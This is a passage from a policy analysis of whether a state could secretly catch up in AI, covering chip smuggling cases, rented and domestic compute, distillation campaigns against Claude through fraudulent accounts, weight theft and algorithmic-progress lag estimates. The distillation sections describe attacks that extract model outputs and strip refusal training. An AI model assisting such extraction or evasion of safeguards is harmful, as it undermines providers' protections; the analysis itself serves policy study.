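An estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e also doesn't mean that anyone in China has a hidden stock of that size. The dealers in the press reports described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one of 2,000. Some buyers are much bigger. According to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, Engadget's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, operators in western China were building dozens of data centers with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, and American officials now believe at least that many have entered the country. Even these chips would have many owners. ChinaTalk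 says that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and that it isn't clear how well other engineers could keep one running.

### The two largest cases

American prosecutors accuse several people connected with Supermicro, a California server maker, of arranging the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China. Engadget identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. Epoch AI estimates the sales at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The prosecutors specify $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025 and allege that most of the rest went there too.

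Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed a problem, because OBON lacked the roughly 100 MW of data center space that so many servers would need. Nvidia replied that a startup in a friendly country may buy equipment before its buildings are ready, and that planning to do so isn't a sign of wrongdoing. Federal agents have since arrested another man over servers containing $300 million worth of chips. In December 2026, The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* still described three people as charged in a case that matches Supermicro's, and mentioned no verdict.

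Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore and, according to press reports that C4ADS cites, the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e by Epoch's conversion, but the gap doesn't show where the chips went, so Epoch allows for the possibility that none reached China. C4ADS found that the company has a complex ownership structure and that some of its owners may have ties to China.

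The US Commerce and Justice departments were criminally investigating Megaspeed in December 2026, The Korea Times reported. Singapore was investigating alleged false declarations about server purchases and whether servers shipped to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere. Singaporean authorities had questioned a former executive but didn't find enough evidence to charge her.

If the allegations are true, both cases show that one intermediary can move more than 100,000 H100e within a couple of years. They also show that a diversion of that size is hard to hide, because each left a buyer with far more chips on paper than anyone could find in its buildings.

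### Chips rented abroad

Renting may give Chinese companies more compute than smuggling does, and most of it is done openly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy research institute, the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 37,000 H100e. Chinese companies also lease about 65 percent of the data center capacity in Johor, Malaysia's main data center hub. Carnegie describes contracts of five to seven years and stresses that such deals were legal under the American rules of the time. Since mid-November 2026, a new American rule has required overseas data centers with Chinese customers to identify their end users.

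No one outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated upper and lower bounds for that amount. She started with the 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, and removing the chips that serve the leading American AI developers left 11 million. After sorting through the smaller owners, she concluded that about 9 million were on the rental market.

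Chinese customers could reach this ceiling only by renting all of those chips. Her floor of 670,000 comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported, and she thinks the true number is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's higher estimate of about a million includes an allowance for undiscovered deals.

Chinese developers seem able to use this compute for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centers in Southeast Asia to train their latest models. ChinaTalk doubts that large runs are possible there because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centers, but this delay seems to matter much less than the connections between the chips, which exchange data constantly during training. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

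Rented chips are more useful for catching up than for hiding a build-up. A party that rented through a front company would have to keep up the pretense for years, and it would lose the chips if the provider or the provider's government cut it off.

### Chips made in China

Chinese chips are useful for a secret project because no foreign company has a record of their sale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100e. Other Chinese designers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, add smaller amounts.

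Memory limits how many of these chips can perform well. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. About half will use slower, more ordinary memory, which Huawei pairs with a chip designed for one stage of inference, processing the user's prompt. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that Chinese firms built before American controls on such memory took effect. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

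With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's 2026 output would have been around 120,000 H100 equivalents, nearly 200 times smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch expects that output to rise to about a million a year by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. Its figures for smuggled memory are very uncertain because they are based on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

Huawei's chips are also harder to train on. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software may improve as more developers use it, but a team working in secret would have more trouble getting outside help.

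Huawei's Horinger data center is an example of a large stock of Chinese chips. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first building started operating in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e. By August 2026, the site had three AI buildings in operation and 81,000 H100e, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI projects that it will have 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

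Outsiders can't say exactly how many chips Horinger contains, even though nobody tried to hide it. Epoch estimates the number from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements, and assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are full because that is the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. If every rack were full, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e, or 26,000 more than Epoch's estimate. That difference is more than twice the stock of 10,000 used as an example earlier.

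Estimates of national production are uncertain enough to hide even more chips. The low and high ends of ChinaTalk's estimate for all AI chips made in China differ by 540,000 H100e. If a government quietly took 50,000 H100e from its manufacturers over several years, the total would change by less than analysts' ordinary margin of error. However, the manufacturers would resist because they have customers waiting.

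### Why a secret chip factory is unlikely

Taking chips from a known factory is far easier than building a secret one. SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older ones that must pattern each layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at roughly 5-nanometer technology, which TSMC has already passed, until at least the end of the decade. China's own advanced lithography machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. A hidden factory would need the same scarce equipment, along with a plant to make high-bandwidth memory and another to package the finished parts.

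A small secret plant would also have difficulty learning to make the chips well. Defects are scattered across a silicon wafer, so a large chip is much more likely to contain one than a small chip. Epoch gives the example of a process in which 70 percent of phone chips work. With the same density of defects, only 12 percent of the largest AI chips would work. Manufacturers improve these rates by making many chips and finding out what went wrong, but a small plant would have few chips to learn from.

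China's publicly known chip factories still can't supply Huawei with enough memory, and a secret one would have to compete with them for machines, materials and people. Building an advanced chip factory without rivals knowing is therefore infeasible for China today, and even more so for a middle power with no chip industry. This could change for China in the 2030s if it learns to build all the chipmaking equipment itself.

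Getting dies from TSMC through an intermediary was easier for Huawei, because it only had to hide who the customer was.

### What one project could hold back

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, which limits where a large hidden stock could come from. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 14 million of 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Adding xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave brings the total that analysts can trace to a named company to between 15 and 16 million.

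The owners of the other 4 to 5 million H100e aren't named in public data. Chinese companies lawfully own a little over a million of them. Most of the rest belong to smaller cloud providers and other Nvidia customers, which King describes as a leftover category in Epoch's data. These chips aren't hidden in any strong sense, since Nvidia or a distributor sold each one to somebody. But a buyer is least likely to attract attention in this part of the market, and 1 percent of it would be 40,000 to 50,000 H100e.

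These totals don't measure how much a single, well-run project could gather without being caught. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. It estimates that a Chinese diversion effort begun a year before such a deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute by the time the deal starts, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80 percent interval assumes that both the Chinese effort and American enforcement are competent.

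Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, is about 3 percent of the world total, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. But smugglers took two years to move those chips, while enforcement was weaker than the scenario assumes. Much of the smuggling also left evidence of what would be a violation under an agreement, and the rest of the chips are scattered among many buyers. The AI Futures Project's lower range is believable for one project that has to leave no clear evidence if enforcement improves before a deal, but the smuggling record is the better guide if it doesn't.

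The AI Futures Project calls its estimate very uncertain and says its team members had different intuitions. A fixed percentage also amounts to more chips each year as the world's stock grows. At the end of 2025, 0.1 to 1.4 percent was between 20,000 and 280,000 H100e. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the same percentages would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000.

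Even the 2025 range covers projects of very different sizes. With Nvidia chips, 20,000 H100e would need about 20 MW, half of what the computing equipment in Horinger's first building uses. At the top of the range, 280,000 H100e would need about 280 MW, well above the 170 MW that the computing equipment at the whole site uses today.

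## Data, model outputs, methods and people

A project with 20,000 hidden chips still needs training data, working methods and people who can apply them. A stronger rival can guard its own models and research files, refuse customers from certain countries and try to keep its researchers, but it can't take back a published paper or a model that people have already downloaded.

### Scarce data and how owners restrict it

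Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of ordinary text. In post-training, it learns from worked examples and graded tasks. Text for pretraining is not China's main problem. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing for tighter controls on China, lists abundant data among Chinese developers' strengths. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* rates Xiaomi's device-usage data and ByteDance's video at least as highly as Apple's or Google's data. A middle power or a startup is likely to have less data of its own.

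Good post-training material is harder to get. To teach a model to repair software, for example, a developer needs many realistic bugs, a working copy of each program for the model to practice on, and a reliable way to check the model's repairs. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding suitable tasks is often the hardest part. A different newsletter, Interconnected, predicts that Chinese suppliers will meet the demand for such material, because preparing data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter.

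Owners can restrict data in several ways. A publisher can license its archive to one developer and refuse another. A company can block access by country, as Anthropic does for customers in China and for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A model provider can also sell answers on the condition that nobody uses them to train a competing model.

Conditions of this last kind are hard to enforce. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that they have existed for years and that providers took no action against the smaller developers who ignored them. Breaking them may not be a crime. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional advisory commission that it was uncertain whether American law on computer crime, copyright or economic espionage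 covers the practice. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that American developers are also accused of training on other people's work without permission.

Synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model, can replace much of what people would otherwise have to produce. Interconnects calls it arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day, though some data still has to come from people. A developer short of data can therefore use computing power to make more. Lambert's team used millions of hours of chip time to produce synthetic data for Olmo 3, an open model. Each million hours would occupy 10,000 chips for about four days, which a hidden project could manage. But the project would also need a good model to generate the data, and its rivals own the best ones.

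### What distillation transfers

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next word. Commercial services don't reveal the full set of these probabilities. Today distillation usually means training a model on written answers collected from a stronger one. The most valuable text to collect is the reasoning trace, the working that the stronger model writes out before it answers. American developers now hide or summarize these traces, partly to prevent copying.

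*The Distillation Game* (2026) independently measured how much the traces add. It trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the output of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the small model scored 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on traces. On MATH, a harder set, it scored 11 percent with answers alone and 12 to 16 percent with traces. The traces apparently brought out a skill the small model nearly had already, and they helped much less on the harder problems. Summaries of the traces helped less than full traces but still improved the model, so hiding the details is only a partial defense.

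Distillation can also fail. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that student models improved in most configurations tested, but that on some tasks at least one student ended up worse than before. Lambert reports that teams building open models have had trouble using the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, less obvious model often works better.

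Reinforcement learning limits how much distillation can do. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised the reasoning accuracy of base models more than distillation did, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, all far smaller than frontier systems. The model being trained has to produce its own attempts, so another company's model can't do this part for it, and Interconnects says that producing them takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

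Distillation is therefore most useful at the start. Lambert gives the example of a developer entering a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. A first set of worked answers from a frontier model would give the developer's own model a starting point. The developer would then have to generate and filter more examples and run extensive reinforcement learning, all on its own chips.

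In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges barely touched on those subjects. The teacher model's training to refuse harmful requests did not carry over. A government that wanted a military system would have little use for that training.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request and the model's answer. Seven months later, Anthropic gave much larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and named four more companies.

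| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
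| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

These counts include some traffic that wasn't new training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. During one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its traffic to clean up traces it had already collected.

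The figure of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. Lawfare describes a letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million from April 22 to June 5. To reach 151 million, Alibaba would have needed to average about 2.2 million exchanges a day for the remaining eight weeks. Alibaba may have kept up that average, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, or Anthropic may have found more traffic from the earlier weeks after it sent the letter.

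Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company competes with the firms it accuses and campaigns for stricter export controls. Other American developers have made similar complaints, which makes it more likely that the practice is widespread but doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American models in a February 12 letter to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It said most of the hostile distillation on its platform seemed to come from China, with some from Russia. OpenAI had earlier told the committee that the reasoning and phrasing of DeepSeek's R1 model resembled those of its own models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models and said such attacks did not come only from China.

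The American government has gone further than the companies. The White House science office published a memo on distillation attacks in the spring. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the core of the developers' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and gave no measurement of how much the campaigns had improved any model.

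Some of the advisory's details are questionable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The list might be right for later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on that model because of the timing. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. It appears to be an attempt by Z.ai, which gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

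DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) interprets the White House memo as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data.

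### How much distillation has added

Nobody has published a comparison of the same large model trained with and without the copied exchanges, which would settle this. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

Lambert made the best independent estimate, in response to the February figures. He assumed that each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The set of worked examples for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and he considered ten times that a reasonable size. By this estimate, the two companies had collected enough to improve their models' post-training noticeably, while the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have been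 negligible.

The September figures change the estimate for DeepSeek, whose two weeks of exchanges in July would have yielded 120 to 300 billion tokens at the same length per exchange. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to at least 1.5 trillion tokens, over seven times what Lambert considered a reasonable set of worked examples. Either the exchanges were much shorter than he assumed, or Alibaba used many of them for something else, such as an earlier stage of training or ordinary engineering work. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build its training systems and study model designs. Such help isn't distillation, but it may matter as much.

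Lambert still doubted in a later post that distillation was crucial, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives reasoning models a good start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected expects that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent startups than for large companies with their own data. But Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to American performance with far less compute.

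These views conflict less than the word "core" suggests. Distillation can save a developer months on a particular skill, but it may do little for one that lacks the chips and engineers to build on it. The volume of copying shows that Chinese developers find it worth paying for, but they might pay for modest gains if the exchanges are cheap. The published evidence falls well short of showing that they could not compete without distillation.

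### Stolen weights and research secrets

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a single disk. Smuggling it would be much easier than smuggling the chips that trained it.

Lohn lists model weights among the things China may want to steal, but he gives no case in which it has stolen them. He told the commission in April 2026 that China had until recently had limited reason to steal AI. That was changing because the best models had begun to give an advantage in cyber operations, and because Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, so a state that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it.

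Keeping a model private therefore prevents distillation and makes the other kind of copying more attractive. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which outsiders can't query freely.

In January 2026, an American court convicted a former Google engineer on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a startup in China. The House committee describes this as the first American conviction for economic espionage related to AI. The case shows that an insider can remove valuable files over time, but not that the startup built anything with them.

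Stolen weights would give a weaker party one finished model. It could run the model without an account, remove its safeguards and train it further. It would also have the output probabilities and full reasoning traces that commercial services hide, so it could distill the model much more effectively. But the weights don't include the training data, the software that prepared it, or the record of experiments that failed. The weaker party would not learn how to make the next model and would still need chips to run this one for many users.

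Written secrets have a similar weakness, because they are hard to use without practical experience. Lohn compares them with the designs for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The machine would be very hard to build from stolen plans and harder to keep running, because much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who have spent years fixing the machines. He adds that this protection is weakening because companies are now writing down their working knowledge for AI agents to use, so a future thief could find much more of it in files.

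### Published methods, open models and researchers

A weaker party can get a great deal without breaking any rule. It can use published methods, and it can download an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone, and have a working system at once. It can run the model privately and use it to generate synthetic data. Lambert suggests that open models may even be easier to learn from than closed ones, since a developer can take them apart and modify them.

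Chinese companies now produce the leading open models, according to Lohn. Open models therefore help middle powers and startups more than they help China, where a hidden project could draw on the domestic industry anyway. The supply of open models may shrink. Anthropic's *2028* says that Chinese developers seem to be keeping more of their best models private.

New methods tend to come from developers with more chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with size, and reasoning models. It predicts that developers with less compute will find new methods more slowly. They can copy methods, but only after the leader reveals something.

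Experienced researchers know things that papers leave out. China has many excellent AI researchers, but it has trouble getting those who leave to return. Epoch AI finds that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Beijing has tried to bring experts back with generous recruitment programs and, according to Lohn, with coercion. He also says that American policies that drove foreign researchers away helped China's efforts. For a small state, a shortage of experienced people could be a bigger obstacle than a lack of data or methods.

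### Which routes suit a hidden project

The routes differ in how long their benefits last and how much the supplier can learn about the party using them. The judgments in this table assume an open race in which frontier models keep improving.

| Route | What it supplies | How soon it dates | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a closed model | Worked examples of chosen skills | When a better teacher appears | Accounts, payments and every prompt |
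| Buying other users' transcripts | Examples of ordinary work, on subjects the buyer didn't choose | When a better teacher appears | Little; the reseller knows the buyer |
| Downloading an open model | A working model and a private teacher | When a better open model appears, which the party can also download | A download at most |
| Stealing weights | One finished closed model | As the frontier moves on | Possible signs of a break-in |
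| Stealing research files | Designs, code and records | Slowly for infrastructure, faster for a particular model | Access records and perhaps a suspect |
| Reading published methods | Ideas, often without the details | Slowly | Almost nothing |
| Hiring researchers | Judgment and unwritten know-how | Slowly, if they keep working on current systems | Who left, and often where they went |

Querying a rival's model is a poor choice for a project that has to stay secret. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It watched MiniMax collect data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic could tell from the prompts which skills each company wanted to improve and sometimes when it planned to release the result.

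Buying transcripts from a reseller hides the buyer better, but the buyer must still avoid exposing the project through its other work. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation work and to monitor its training runs. That would have given Anthropic a view of the project even though SenseTime had bought its transcripts from someone else.

A careful party would therefore train with published methods, open models and its own synthetic data, even though it would start somewhat behind the best closed models. China could staff such a project from its existing industry. A smaller state might have to hire people whose former employers would notice where they went. In either case, the party could get enough data and methods without its rival's knowledge, so a lack of them is unlikely to stop a project that already has the chips.

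An agreement that limits training runs would make the weights of already trained models more valuable. A party that downloads or steals a trained model gains its abilities without the training run that inspectors are looking for. If the agreement also stopped the frontier from advancing, the model would not soon become obsolete.

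## How much capability a small compute stock can buy

A weaker party that has hidden chips, data and working methods must still turn them into a system worth having. The second premise of a secret catch-up is that a compute stock small enough to hide is enough for this and for the experiments that come first. The AI Futures Project put the range for a well-run hidden effort at 20,000 to 280,000 H100e at the end of 2025. This section uses stocks of 10,000 and 100,000 H100e as examples, one below that range and one inside it.

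### From chips to training runs

At 35 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100e perform about 3×10^23 FLOP a day and 100,000 perform about 3×10^24. Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the daily figure gives its length in days. The table shows run lengths and capability scores for four models, based on training compute estimates and scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Model | Released | Score | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100e | Time on 100,000 H100e |
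|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.0 | 2.1×10^25 | 69 days | 7 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5×10^26 | 4.5 years | 165 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6×10^25 | 218 days | 22 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8×10^24 | 19 days | 2 days |

Epoch AI labels the training figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the scores. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that results follow an S-shaped curve σ, which runs from 0 to 100 percent:

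score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Fitting this equation to 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 tests made it possible to compare models that had never taken the same test. A single capability number leaves out some differences between models. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images.

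A training run the size of Grok 4's would take longer on 10,000 H100e than the chips' useful life. But six and a half months after Grok 4, Moonshot reached about the same score with roughly 1/86 of the compute, and 10,000 H100e could repeat that run in under three weeks. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek's V3, whose final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million on the more powerful H100. Ten thousand H800s would finish the DeepSeek run in under twelve days.

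If we count only the final training run, a compute stock that fits in one modest building can produce a model close to the best of mid-2025. That model would be well behind by the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4.

### Better methods help both sides

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more parties can afford a given level of performance over time. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance over time, which helps the leader as well as everyone else.

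The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability can fall sharply. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Some of that saving came from cheaper hardware, since AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. A hidden project that can't easily replace its chips gets only the saving that comes from better methods.

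DeepSeek's record illustrates the performance effect. Its R1 model of May 2025 took about 4.0×10^24 FLOP and scored 142.2 on Epoch's index. In December, V3.2 scored 146.5 with hardly any more compute. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI went from 147.3 with o3 to 153.7 with GPT-5.2, so DeepSeek's gap to OpenAI grew from about five points to seven. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the widening may be noise, but there is no evidence here that better methods alone were closing the gap.

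Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the parties with the most compute to reach each new capability first, and to have advanced further by the time others reach it. They add that leaders have widened the gap by spending more. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

They also describe a case in which followers catch up. If performance reaches a ceiling, beyond which further improvement is impossible or useless, the leader stops gaining while the access effect continues. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has helped little since. An international agreement that caps AI capability would create a similar ceiling for everyone who obeyed it.

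### A formula for the lag

The access effect leads to a rough estimate of how long a smaller party stays behind. Suppose the leader trains a system with C FLOP, and the weaker party can afford C/R. If better methods cut the compute needed for that system by a factor of g each year, the system takes C/g^t after t years. The weaker party can train it when this has fallen to C/R, which happens when g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives:

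lag in years = ln R / ln g

With a tenfold disadvantage and a tenfold yearly fall in needs, the lag is one year. With a hundredfold disadvantage it is two.

| Leader's compute advantage (R) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months |
| 200 | 4.8 years | 3.0 years | 1.9 years |

The lag rises slowly with R. A party with 1/200 of the leader's compute is only 2.3 times as far behind as a party with 1/10. This is the best argument for paying attention to a small hidden stock.

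The formula's most important assumption is that the leader's methods reach the follower as soon as the leader uses them. Publications, open models and staff who change jobs spread many methods, but some take time to reach the follower and some never do. If the methods arrive a year late, the lag is a year longer. If none arrive, g is whatever the follower can achieve with its own researchers and a small stock of chips for experiments. Pilz and colleagues note that frontier developers have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4.

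The formula also uses the value of R from when the leader trained the system. World AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the leader's compute grew at that rate while the hidden stock stayed the same size, R would keep rising. With g at 3, the hidden project would need almost two years to repeat each year of the leader's progress. With g at 16, it would need about sixteen months. In an open race, the project would therefore keep falling further behind, even though its own models kept improving.

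The formula doesn't account for differences in how efficiently developers use their chips, which can be large. Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, for example, differ 86-fold in compute. If better methods alone explained that gap, compute needs would be falling more than 3,000-fold a year. It is much more likely that xAI used compute less carefully than Moonshot did.

### Why estimates of progress differ

In 2024, Ho and other researchers estimated that pretraining compute needs had fallen about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, and most later work starts from that figure. A newer method from Ho and colleagues gives a higher rate, which they describe as broadly consistent with earlier findings. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher rate.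 It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the minimum training compute needed to reach each level of capability fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, the fall in compute needed to repeat something a developer has already done. A follower can use the leader's model to generate training data, and it knows that the goal is reachable. Other researchers study how far improved methods advance the frontier, where nobody has such help. The threefold figure also leaves out post-training, where much of the recent improvement has occurred. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes three published estimates that compute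 needs halve every six to eight months and argues that their agreement is a coincidence. Two of them cover the compute needed to train a model, and the third covers the compute needed to run one.

Catch-up is the right quantity for a hidden project. But a single project will probably do worse than MIRI's figures, because those figures track whichever developer in the world used the least compute at each date.

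The data are also thin. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists rates for separate capability levels that run from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. The lowest covers only five weeks of releases. A critic argued in the comments that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, caused the result. When the author removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. Two other objections were stronger. Newer models may be tuned to the tests, and reasoning models do part of their work after training, using compute that isn't counted as training compute.

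In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the lowest training compute, about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, of any model at a certain high score on the index MIRI used. The same critic forecast that within a year some developer would reach nearly the same score with about 3×10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, and gave an 80 percent range from 6×10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. A training run of 3×10^23 FLOP would take one day on 10,000 H100e. The critic was skeptical of the method, but this estimate of g for the next year was fairly close to that of the method's author.

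Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining, which range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins. Some of these estimates assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to one critic, that assumption may have made an earlier estimate by the essay's author as much as nine times too high. The essay's best guess for all of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

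The essay also discusses where the gains come from, which affects how much of them a small project can expect. Better data probably accounts for a large share. In one early case, researchers used distillation to keep 97 percent of a language model's performance with 3 percent of the original compute. A project can get such a saving only if it has a good model to distill from.

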